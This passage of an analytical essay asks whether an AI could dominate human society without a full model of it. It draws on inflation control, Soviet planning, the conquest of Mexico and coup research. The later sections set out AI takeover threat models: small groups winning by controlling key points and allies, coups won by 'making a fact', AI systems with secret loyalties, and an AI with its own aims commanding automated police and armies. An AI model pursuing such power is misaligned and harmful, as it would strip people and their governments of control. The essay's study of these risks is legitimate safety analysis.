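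Animals also never organised against humans. A mammoth could run from a spear, but it could not work out where spears came from or warn mammoths in the next valley. Even so, resistance made a difference. Svenning and colleagues discuss the idea that Africa lost fewer large animals because its animals had evolved alongside human hunters, though nobody knows what form the adaptation took. Diseases that kept human numbers down may also have helped. Australia's rabbits evolved resistance to two viruses without understanding either. People facing a hostile AI could do much more. They could study its methods, share what they learned within hours, cut off its electricity and set traps.

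The usual answer is that an AI would not have to act alone or slowly. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a hypothetical AI that is more capable than whole firms and societies, never sleeps, and has enough computing power to act at scale. Many copies of one system could divide the work as a human population does. They would also start with much of the written knowledge that took people thousands of years to collect, because language models already absorb it.

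This answer addresses the objection about numbers well, but the one about time only partly. A copied AI can think faster than a person, but it cannot make an election or a harvest happen sooner. Inherited knowledge can replace some of the trial and error, especially since there are records of many attempts by people to dominate others. But the AI's opponents can read the same records, and some of them will have AI systems of their own.

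Schnurer (2024) draws a more comforting lesson from ecology, that people might find a niche beside powerful machines. Bacteria, dogs and maize have all got humans to do work for them, and many other species have survived human dominance or benefited from it. But this argument is about life under dominance, and it gives no reason to think that machines couldn't become dominant. A species can also thrive in this sense without controlling its own fate, as cattle do, which outweigh every other kind of livestock but are killed when farmers choose.

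The comparison refutes the general claim that nobody can dominate a complex system without a full model of it. It provides little evidence about how likely an AI takeover is, since humans may have succeeded in large part because the animals couldn't understand what was happening. A defender of premise 2 can still make a narrower claim that no example involving animals can test: a full model becomes necessary when the system consists of people who understand the attempt and resist it.

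## Central banks and central planners

Unlike mammoths or sparrows, the people in an economy can understand an attempt to control it and change what they do in response. Governments have tried to control economies in two very different ways, both without good forecasts. Central banks try to keep one average, the rate of inflation, near a target. Soviet planners tried to decide what every factory and farm would produce. Central banks have been much more successful, mainly because their goal is more limited.

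### Controlling inflation by feedback

Many central banks aim for inflation of 2% a year, and their main tool is the short-term interest rate. When a central bank raises this rate, loans cost more, people and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to put up their prices.

Suppose inflation is x percentage points above the target and would stay there if the bank did nothing. The bank raises the interest rate, after allowing for inflation, by φx points, where φ is the strength of its response. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation in the next period by a points. The next deviation from the target is then

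x − aφx = (1 − aφ)x

The bank chooses φ but knows a only roughly. The deviation shrinks as long as 1 − aφ is between −1 and 1, which means aφ is between 0 and 2. If φ is 0.5, the rule works for any a between 0 and 4. The table starts with inflation 4 points above the target.

| True effect, a | Deviation is multiplied by | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
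| −1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 4 | −6 | 9 | −13.5 | 20.25 |

A bank that believes a is 1 when it is 3 will overshoot but get close to the target just as fast. It has to know that higher interest rates lower inflation and that the effect is not enormous. By contrast, a bank that assumed a was 1 and tried to remove the whole deviation with a single rise of 4 points would end up 8 points below the target if a were 3.

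Like the heater's controller in the draughty room, the bank can keep the deviation small without forecasting shocks such as a jump in the oil price, if it corrects quickly enough.

Delay makes this much harder. Suppose a is 1 and φ is 0.5, but each change in the interest rate takes four periods longer to work. Inflation stays 4 points above the target until period 4, because none of the bank's rate changes has taken effect yet. The bank keeps interest rates high all that time, and those high rates go on pushing inflation down after it has returned to the target. Inflation is 7 points too low by period 10 and 11.5 points too high by period 19, and the swings keep growing. With φ at 0.5, one extra period of delay cuts the largest safe value of a from 4 to 2, and four extra periods cut it to about 0.7.

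The bank can respond more gently. If φ is 0.1, the swings almost disappear, but inflation takes nine periods to fall from 4 points above the target to 2 points above it. Alternatively, the bank can respond to a forecast of inflation at the time the interest rate change takes effect. A perfect forecast would bring back the original rule, and it would only need to look as far ahead as the delay.

Real central banks do some of both. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He writes that central banks need forecasts because their decisions take time to affect the economy, so policymakers must take a view of where the economy is going, at least in broad terms, and keep updating it.

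### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation rose sharply around the world in 2021 and 2022, and almost nobody predicted how far it would go. The Bank of England's forecasts of inflation a year ahead were typically off by 0.64 percentage points from 2015 to 2019, and by 4.60 points between the spring of 2021 and the autumn of 2023. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Swedish central bank did slightly worse, and the average forecast from outside economists was off by 4.67 points.

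Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a 520% rise in British gas prices between the start of 2021 and August 2022. But the review also found out-of-date software and serious shortcomings in the Bank's main economic model. Staff started each forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments, which can hide that the economy has changed. Bernanke recommended paying less attention to the central forecast and working out more alternative scenarios, such as what would happen if energy prices rose further.

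The forecasts were bad, but they still contained information. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared them with the simple guess that inflation would stay the same. The table shows the average size of the errors from 2019 to 2023, in percentage points.

| Forecast for | Bank of England | "No change" guess |
|---|---|---|
| The current quarter | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| One year ahead | 2.39 | 3.09 |
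| Three years ahead | 3.06 | 3.56 |

A simple extrapolation from past inflation predicted inflation three years ahead slightly better than the Bank did, with an average error of 2.93 points. The Bank therefore understood the present well but predicted the following year poorly, which is a serious handicap if its actions take about a year to work.

Central banks also reacted late. Most of the banks Bernanke compared began raising interest rates in late 2021 or early 2022, and the ECB waited until July 2022. The Bank of England at first expected the spike to be temporary. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank put too much faith in expectations staying "anchored", meaning that firms and households would keep expecting inflation to return to target.

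When central banks did act, they acted forcefully. *The effectiveness and transmission of monetary policy in the euro area* (Lane, 2024) reports that the ECB raised its interest rate by 3.5 percentage points in six meetings. Euro area inflation fell from 10% at the end of 2022 to 2.7% a year later, below the 3.6% the ECB had forecast. By the summer of 2024, according to *Post-Pandemic Global Inflation, Disinflation, and Central Bank Policy Responses* (Clarida, 2025), inflation in the advanced economies was back to "2 point something" and central banks were starting to cut interest rates.

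Economists disagree about how much of this was central banks' doing. *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2024) attributes most of the rise to energy prices, food prices and shortages, and most of the fall to the fading of those shocks. The IMF's *Inflation's Rise and Fall* (2024) attributes half of the fall in US inflation after February 2023 to fading shocks and half to a cooling economy. *Does Monetary Policy Tightening Reduce Inflation?* (Najjar and Shapiro, 2025) estimates that weaker demand lowered US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, by 2 percentage points after the summer of 2022. Beckworth and Horan (2025) give demand a much larger role, attributing more than 85% of excess US inflation in 2022 to it. If they are right, policymakers had more influence over inflation than the other estimates imply, and used it badly.

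Raising interest rates may also have kept high inflation from lasting. The BIS, an international institution that serves central banks, simulated what would have happened if those banks had not raised rates. Borrowing would have become much cheaper after allowing for inflation, and the extra spending would have kept inflation high. Bernanke and Blanchard add that similar price shocks in the 1970s had much more lasting effects. They think the difference is largely because wages caught up less with prices this time, and because more credible central banks had made people more confident that inflation would stay low. If so, central banks controlled inflation partly through what people believed they would do.

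Central banks were lucky that the shocks reversed, so the fall in inflation is only moderate evidence for feedback control. Still, they got inflation back near the target within about two years of the worst forecasting failure in decades. Acting earlier would not clearly have been better. The Banque de France simulated an ECB that started raising rates in early 2022 and went up to 5%. In the simulation, inflation fell faster, but the euro area had a year-long recession and a significant risk of inflation below the target. *Successful vs. Failed Disinflations* finds that countries actually brought inflation down in 2022–24 with essentially no loss of output on average.

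### What planners could not know

A central bank can keep inflation at 2% without deciding the price of any particular good or service. The sceptic's case is much stronger when a controller wants to decide what an economy makes and who gets it.

The economist Ludwig von Mises made the classic argument against central planning in a 1920 essay on socialism. Suppose a railway can be built through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more steel and engineers, and the longer route needs more land and fuel. In a market, a builder can compare the two by adding up prices, which reflect what other people would pay for the same steel or land. If the state owns all the steel, land and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then know how much of each resource a route needs, but not which route uses resources worth less to society overall.

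In the 1930s the socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for each good, raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. This is feedback control, much like the central bank's rule, and it requires no forecast.

Friedrich Hayek objected that prices set by central planners would change too slowly and too crudely. A central bank corrects one number, whereas the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, by the economist Alec Nove's estimate, and a shortage of one affects the production of many others. The planners could not respond separately to everything that went wrong, which is the problem Ashby's law describes.

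Hayek's deeper objection, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), was that the information planners need does not exist in any one place. A shipper may know about a half-empty vessel leaving tomorrow, and a foreman may know which machine is about to break. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why.

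Lange later wrote that computers could solve the planners' equations almost instantly. But Hayek's objection was about where the numbers in the equations come from. People often don't know how cheaply they could make something, or what they would give up to have it, until they face the choice. Modern sensors and AI systems can collect far more of this knowledge than any Soviet ministry could. Very large companies also plan their internal operations in great detail, but they rely on outside markets for most of their prices, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could plan a whole economy.

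Hayek thought that economies were partly predictable. In a 1964 essay and again in his 1974 Nobel lecture, he distinguished predictions of patterns from predictions of details. An economist can predict that holding rents far below the market level will cause a shortage of flats, but not which families will go without one. Hayek advised against using such knowledge for detailed steering and compared its sensible use to gardening, in which people create good conditions for growth but do not shape each leaf. But a prediction of a pattern is a partial model, and it can be useful to someone who wants power, as when a ruler expects unpaid soldiers to desert without knowing which ones will go first.

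### When people respond to being controlled

Soviet planners depended on reports from people they rewarded for good figures. In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region near Moscow, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year. The region delivered about 150,000 tonnes, as promised, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. To reach the target, officials had slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, taken animals from farm workers and bought meat in other regions. They promised 180,000 tonnes for 1960 but delivered about 30,000, and Larionov killed himself.

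In terms of the central bank's rule, the planners had the wrong sign on the parameter *a*. The harder they pushed for meat, the less the region could produce, but the figure they were watching rose for a year before it collapsed. To prevent this, they would have had to model cattle farming and also know how officials would behave when their careers depended on one number.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Economists had found, for example, that the amount of money in an economy moved together with inflation. In 1980 the British government set a target of 7% to 11% annual growth for one broad measure of money. The measure grew by nearly 20%, yet inflation fell sharply over the next few years. It had stopped being a good guide to inflation, partly because banks had changed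 how they did business.

Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why economic models are especially vulnerable to this. These models describe how people behaved under past policies, but people act partly on what they expect the government to do. In the 1960s, for instance, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, and some governments hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. If workers expect prices to rise by 2% and prices rise by 5%, labour becomes cheaper than planned and firms hire more people. Once workers expect 5%, they ask for wages to match and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

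These arguments count against anyone who tries to control a society by finding regularities in its past. They count less against a controller who keeps measuring and leaves a wide margin for error. For example, the rule in the first table still works if people's reactions change a from 1 to 3. Central banks even benefit from the behaviour that Lucas described, because firms that expect inflation to return to 2% raise their prices by less.

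But few people want to defeat a target for low inflation, whereas many would try to defeat an attempt to rule them. They could hide what they were doing or feed the controller false figures, as the officials in Ryazan did when much less was at stake. An AI trying to steer a society against its will would have to work out which of its measurements to trust, and collecting more data would not solve that problem.

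### Making society simpler

A controller who cannot model a society may be able to make it easier to model. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott studied how states do this. He calls a society "legible" when officials can understand it from a distance. In a village where people have no fixed surnames, measure grain in local baskets and share land by custom, an outsider can hardly tell who owes what. States therefore introduced surnames, standard measures, land registers and censuses. With a list of names and fields, an official who had never visited the village could tax its farmers and conscript their sons.

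Much of society's complexity gets in a ruler's way, and rulers have often removed it, just as farmers clear a forest and fence the field. The sceptic therefore has to show more than that society is too complex to model as it stands.

Scott also argues that simplification causes disasters, because it removes things whose importance nobody had noticed. In his first example, German foresters began in the late eighteenth century to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew well, partly because it used the rich soil left by the old forest. Later crops did worse, and in some places production fell by 20–30%, because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and insects that kept the soil fertile.

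According to Scott, the worst disasters happen when a state that simplifies society also has great confidence in its own scientific plans, is willing to use force, and rules people who are too weak to resist. Resistance helps correct mistakes, because a government finds out sooner that an order was wrong if farmers can refuse it or complain.

All these conditions held when the Soviet government forced peasants onto collective farms from 1929. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* gives figures for what followed.

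| | 1928 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle (millions) | 70.5 | 38.4 |
| Grain harvest (million tonnes) | about 73 | about 68 |
| Grain taken by the state (million tonnes) | about 11 | about 23 |

Collectivisation was a catastrophe as a way to produce more food. Most estimates of the deaths in the resulting famine lie between five and nine million. But the state took twice as much grain as before from a smaller harvest, because a few hundred thousand collective farms were much easier to watch than some 25 million households. Scott considers this control over the countryside the policy's real achievement.

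### Holding power while plans fail

The Soviet Communist Party ruled for more than seventy years, through the famine of the 1930s and then decades of shortages, missed targets and false reports. How it first took power is a separate question, but keeping power did not require a model that could run the economy. The party needed to know who was organising against it and whether the army and police would obey, and it employed a great many informers to find out.

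Mises and Hayek were therefore largely right about steering, but their argument hardly applies to dominance. A ruler who can't keep shops supplied with shoes in the right sizes can still have the power to arrest anyone who complains in public.

Economic failure helped bring down the Soviet system, since slow growth was one of the main reasons for the reforms of the 1980s, which loosened the party's hold. Few people inside or outside the party foresaw how quickly the collapse would come, so the party also understood its own subjects poorly. Failing to steer an economy can weaken a regime's control, but in the Soviet case this took generations.

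A dominant actor can keep power without planning everything. From 1978 the Chinese Communist Party allowed farmers to sell part of their crops at market prices, and it later let private companies grow. It gave up much of its detailed control over production but kept its political power. A dominant AI could likewise leave markets running and tax them, in which case it would not need to solve the problem Mises described.

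In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, the physicist Dirk Helbing (2015) doubts that a superintelligent machine would run a society well as a modern "wise king". It might learn more slowly than the world changes, and data about the past are a poor guide to sudden shifts. If it pursued the wrong goal, people might not notice the harm for years. Helbing also expects central control to make people more alike, which would leave a society less inventive and less able to recover from shocks.

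Yet Helbing's answer to whether anyone could run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion is "probably yes", though not well and not for long. There is a good case that they would run it badly, and the Soviet record supports it. The claim that their rule would be short is more doubtful. Helbing expected China to begin a major move towards democracy within a few years of 2015, but the Communist Party still rules. Human dictatorships also tend to be weakest when a leader dies and others fight over the succession, and a machine might never need a successor.

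## Small groups that seized states

The Soviet Communist Party was a minority when it first seized power. Small groups have also seized power in many other countries, and few of them could have forecast how the country would react. The conquest of Mexico and several hundred modern coups show how much such groups needed to predict and how they recovered from their mistakes.

### The conquest of Mexico

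In 1519 Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba to Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants, and took tribute from several million people in other towns. Cortés knew almost nothing about any of these people when he landed.

Cortés learned about the Aztecs' subjects during the expedition itself. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a Maya town had given to the Spaniards, spoke the Aztecs' language. Through her, he heard towns near the coast complain about the tribute the Aztecs demanded. He could therefore predict that some of the emperor's subjects would welcome a chance to rebel, but not what any particular town would do. Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, attacked the Spaniards for about two weeks before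 deciding they would be more useful as allies.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 with several thousand Tlaxcalans. He later wrote that within days he had taken the emperor, Moctezuma, prisoner and begun to rule through him. The historian Matthew Restall, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), doubts this and thinks that Moctezuma stayed in charge for months. While Cortés was away fighting a force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. By the summer of 1520 the Spaniards certainly held Moctezuma, but he was not much use to them because people no longer obeyed him. They ignored his appeals for calm and rallied behind his brother Cuitláhuac.

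Moctezuma died during the revolt, and on the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled the city. Cortés admitted to losing 150 of them, but other accounts put the number several times higher. Thousands of their allies died too. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could easily have killed them. The Aztecs offered Tlaxcala an alliance, and its leaders debated the offer but rejected it.

Cortés then gave up trying to rule through a captive and set out to isolate the capital. He and his allies won over or defeated the towns around the lake, and built thirteen small warships to stop canoes from bringing in food. Meanwhile smallpox, which had probably arrived with the force from Cuba, killed Cuitláhuac and a large part of the city's population. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, after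 a siege that Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* says lasted three months.

Cortés's model of Mexico included little more than who resented whom. He did not foresee the epidemic or the revolt, which nearly killed him. He recovered because he had somewhere to retreat to and nearly a year to try something else.

### Whether the conquest is a precedent for AI takeover

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues from history that an AI in a laboratory, with hardly any money or equipment, would not need godlike powers to take over, because it would not have to be stronger than everyone else combined. Besides Cortés, he discusses Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca empire in the 1530s, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

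Kokotajlo thinks these men won partly through better technology, but that their advantage was far from godlike. He says their guns took two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards in Mexico gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also suggests that the Spaniards had more experience with unfamiliar peoples than the Incas did. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process, in which a conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better choice than the rivals. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings in allies for the next battle.

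Historians have disputed that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall attributes the outcome mainly to disease and to divisions among the indigenous peoples, with steel weapons as a further advantage. Kokotajlo agrees that Cortés had many indigenous allies, and estimates that they made up 98% of his army. Cortés counted about 900 Spaniards before the siege of Tenochtitlan. If they were the other 2%, there were about 44,000 allies.

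Disease can't explain Afonso's success, since the people he fought had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. But Afonso mostly took ports and left the inland societies alone. So none of the three cases shows a small group with slightly better equipment taking over a large society that was healthy and united.

The allies' role weakens the claim that the conquistadors were strong enough to win by themselves. But it supports the claim that someone can dominate a society through a few key points, because those points came to matter through the allies. Mexico already had local rulers who could raise troops and collect tribute, and one participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk points out that the Spaniards at first kept these rulers in place and worked through them. The Spaniards therefore did not need to steer millions of people in detail from the top, which the work on driver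 nodes suggests they couldn't have done.

Allies also supplied much of the knowledge that Cortés lacked. The Tlaxcalans knew the roads, the towns and the Aztec way of fighting. A newcomer who can draw on allies' partial models needs a much less complete model himself, but he then depends on people who have their own aims. If Tlaxcala had accepted the Aztec offer of an alliance against the Spanish in 1520, Cortés would probably be a minor figure in Mexican history.

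Afonso depended less on allies and more on geography. Winds in the Indian Ocean blow from the southwest for about half the year and from the northeast the other half, so merchant ships followed a regular timetable through a few straits. Portugal could tax or block much of this trade from a handful of forts while knowing little about the countries the goods came from. But Afonso failed to capture Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, and rival merchants kept using that route.

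Societies without such key points were much harder to conquer. The Maya of Yucatán had many small states and no emperor. The Spaniards began their campaign there in 1527, six years after Tenochtitlan fell, but the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

For an AI, the equivalent of Tlaxcala would be a company, faction or government that expected to gain from working with it. Such an ally could be acting sensibly. Tlaxcala's leaders judged correctly that the Spaniards could help them defeat the Aztecs, and their people received better treatment than others after the conquest, but the leaders could not have foreseen three centuries of Spanish rule. In this case, the difficulty of predicting a society hurt the people who could have stopped the takeover more than it hurt the Spaniards.

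### How a few soldiers win over an army

In a coup, people inside a state, usually soldiers, try to remove its leader illegally. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968) explains why a small number of them may be enough. They need to control only a small but critical part of the state, which they use to separate the government from the rest. They do this by arresting a few leaders and seizing a few offices and communications centres. Most officials take no part, and when they go to work the next morning, their orders come from somebody else.

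According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Luttwak saw a coup as something like a battle, usually decided by speed, secrecy and tactical skill. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh instead treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Soldiers don't want to fire on their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so they support whichever side they expect to win. Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their own politics had little to do with which side they chose.

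Suppose that an officer would gain b by joining a coup that succeeds and lose c by joining one that fails, in both cases compared with staying out. If the officer thinks the chance of success is p, joining is worthwhile when

pb − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p > c/(b + c)

If an officer would lose three times as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one, they join only if they think the chance of success is above 75%. The gain includes escaping punishment by the new rulers, so an officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them. If the plotters threaten everyone who stays out, and this raises the gain until it equals the loss, the threshold falls to 50%.

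An army can therefore keep obeying a government that nobody in it likes. If every officer would join a coup only if it had at least a 75% chance of success, and they all believe it has a 20% chance, nobody joins and the coup fails, as they expected. If they all believe it has a 90% chance, they all join and it succeeds, even if their opinion of the government is the same.

Predicting a coup's result from what individual officers want can be very difficult. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem in 1978, using riots as an example. Suppose an army has ten commanders and one of them starts a coup. Each of the other nine will join once the chance of success seems high enough, and they estimate that chance by the share of commanders who have already joined. Their thresholds are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 85%. The first rebel makes the share 10%, which is enough for the commander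 with the 5% threshold. That raises the share to 20%, so the next commander joins, and eventually all ten do. But if the lowest threshold were 15% instead of 5%, nobody would follow the first rebel, so a small change in one commander's threshold would make the coup fail.

Plotters who relied on forecasting would need to know the commanders' thresholds very accurately. But if they can convince all the commanders that the coup has a 90% chance of success, they don't need this information, because everyone joins in both versions of the example. They control what the army's officers expect instead of modelling how the army would react to events.

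This explains why plotters are so keen to capture broadcasting stations. According to Orbach, Singh advises plotters to use the broadcast to say that they have already won and that the important commanders support them, rather than to justify the coup. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". The researcher Tom Davidson describes another method from Singh's book in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The plotters call a meeting of senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. When nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others really have agreed.

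The announcement has to be believable, so plotters also need some visible force, such as troops outside the presidential palace. Senior generals can do this more easily than junior officers, and their coups succeed more often. The theory also explains why most coups involve little bloodshed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

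Plotters still need a partial model. They have to know which officers could stop them, where those officers get their information and what those officers would believe. That is much less than a model of the whole country, but plotters often get it wrong.

### When plotters misjudge the reaction

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev but did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the parliament in Moscow and called for resistance, which made him "an alternative source of legitimacy", in the words of Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016). His supporters spread false reports that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, the plotters had far more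 force than Yeltsin. But they came to doubt that their soldiers would obey them, cancelled their attack on the parliament and gave up after three days.

In Turkey, on 15 July 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster, as the theory seems to recommend, but their coup still failed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan escaped capture and spoke to the country by video call on an iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Cook (2016), in *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups. Here’s Why This One Failed*, thinks the plotters misjudged how much their country had changed.

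The Turkish plotters had also prepared badly. Henri Barkey, a Turkey specialist, told Young (2017) that there were too few soldiers, many of them did not seem to know what they were supposed to be doing, and the state channel had only a small audience. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* says the plotters acted in haste because they expected to be arrested the next morning. They tried to persuade the chief of staff to join them, then tried to force him, but he refused. On the night of the coup attempt, 249 people died.

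Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that a coup has to look inevitable, so plotters should shut down any station they are not using. Turkey fits his theory by that standard. Orbach answers that nobody can silence every channel in a modern country, so each side will have to compete to be believed while the other is still talking. He also thinks Turkey shows that civilians matter more than Singh allows. That seems right, although the crowds may have mattered mostly because soldiers saw them and changed their minds about who would win.

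Orbach's other criticism is that expectations depend on what soldiers already believe. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Most officers regarded him as divine, and support for the rebels collapsed. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. The plot therefore depended on a single bomb, which Hitler survived. Unlike Cortés after his expulsion from Tenochtitlan, the plotters had no way to correct for this failure.

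Singh's evidence also comes from few countries, with seven of his eight detailed cases from Ghana. Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, adds that he sometimes overstates the effect of messages. In Ghana in 1967, for example, plotters controlled the information officers received, but loyal officers arrested them anyway. A popular government may be hard to overthrow with any message. The coordination theory explains a good deal about coups, but plotters also have to know when officers will refuse to be persuaded.

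### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 coup attempts, almost exactly half of which succeeded. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Duzor and Williamson (2023), in *Coups in Africa*, give the same project's totals up to October 2023, and the success rate had hardly changed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate count, covers 1945 to early 2026 and also includes conspiracies that never became attempts.

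| Source | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Duzor and Williamson | 1950–October 2023 | 492 | 245 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

Coup attempts have become rarer since the 1960s, but a larger share of them have succeeded. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, and Duzor and Williamson report that the success rate has also been high in the past decade. In 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed in Benin, according to UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026). Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their list, and they plan to revise their data substantially.

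The officers who took power in Madagascar did not need to foresee the crisis that made it possible. Young people began protesting on 25 September 2025 about water and electricity cuts. On 11 October part of an army unit responsible for personnel and administration joined them, and the president left the country. Three days later the unit announced that it had taken control, and its colonel soon became interim president. UNDP lists poverty, corruption and distrust of the courts among the underlying causes, but these had existed for years, and nobody could have predicted the date from them.

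The success rate of one half counts only coups that were attempted, so it probably overstates the chance that soldiers who start plotting a coup will end up ruling the country. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters are unlikely to act without some assurance of success, because they risk prison or death if they fail. Suppose that 100 groups plot a coup, 80 decide that it is hopeless, and the other 20 attempt it, ten of them successfully. The success rate is then one half, although only a tenth of the groups took power. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years.

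The Cline Center's figures for conspiracies correct only part of this bias, because most people who consider a coup and decide against it leave no record. Researchers also cannot simply add every reported plot, because governments invent some to justify repression. This is partly why Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their count.

Stories of conquest have a similar bias, since people remember Cortés and forget the expeditions that starved. Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas without finding much and then died. In 1528, for example, the commander whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Kokotajlo can reply that there were only two great empires in the Americas, and small Spanish forces brought down both. That makes pure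 luck a less likely explanation, but two empires are a very small sample, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, so their successes were not independent.

One real success still refutes the version of premise 2 that requires a full model, no matter how many failures people have forgotten. But the bias matters when estimating how likely a takeover is, because the famous cases make seizing power look much easier than it was for the average person who tried.

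### What AI would change

Coup plotters today need other people's help, and those people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. The report concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attacks. It considers the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and it identifies three dangers.

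- **AI systems loyal to one person.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that follow the leader's orders.
- **Secret loyalties.** The people who build an AI system could make it loyal to themselves in a way that tests do not reveal, and other institutions might then put it to use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the use of powerful AI while their opponents have nothing comparable.

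An officer weighs b against c and considers what the other officers will do. A machine built to obey one person does neither, so its threshold is effectively zero. The plotter therefore no longer has to control anyone's expectations or guess how an army will react. Davidson adds that such machines wouldn't have to be a majority. If 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough.

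This would also mean that a plotter had to model less of society. Human soldiers have families, political opinions and friends in other units, which is partly why Turkey's plotters misjudged them.

Forethought's argument depends on armies handing a large share of their work to machines, and on the people who check those machines failing to notice, or accepting, that the machines are loyal to one person. Neither has happened. An army that bought its systems from several rival developers, or insisted on systems that refuse illegal orders, would keep much of the present obstacle to a small group seizing power. The analysis is therefore better evidence about what governments should avoid than about what is likely to happen.

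A coup of this kind would still leave a human in charge, but an AI system with its own aims could use the same position. If machines did most of a state's policing and fighting and obeyed that system instead of any person, it would face fewer of the refusals that stopped the plotters in Moscow.

### Keeping power, and reaching beyond one state

Holding power for seven days is a very low standard for dominance. Burkina Faso has had nine successful coups since 1950, according to Duzor and Williamson. The colonel who took power there in January 2022 lost it to another officer that September. A group that takes power by convincing everyone that it has already won can lose power when another group does the same.

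Governing also requires far more cooperation than a coup does. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it had to hand power back. Its soldiers could not force the whole country to work for them. States have usually dealt with this problem by making society easier to supervise, as Scott described, and that takes years. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could also reduce this dependence on cooperation by doing the work of people who refuse. It would have to run power stations, farms and hospitals as well as an army, which is a much larger task than seizing a capital.

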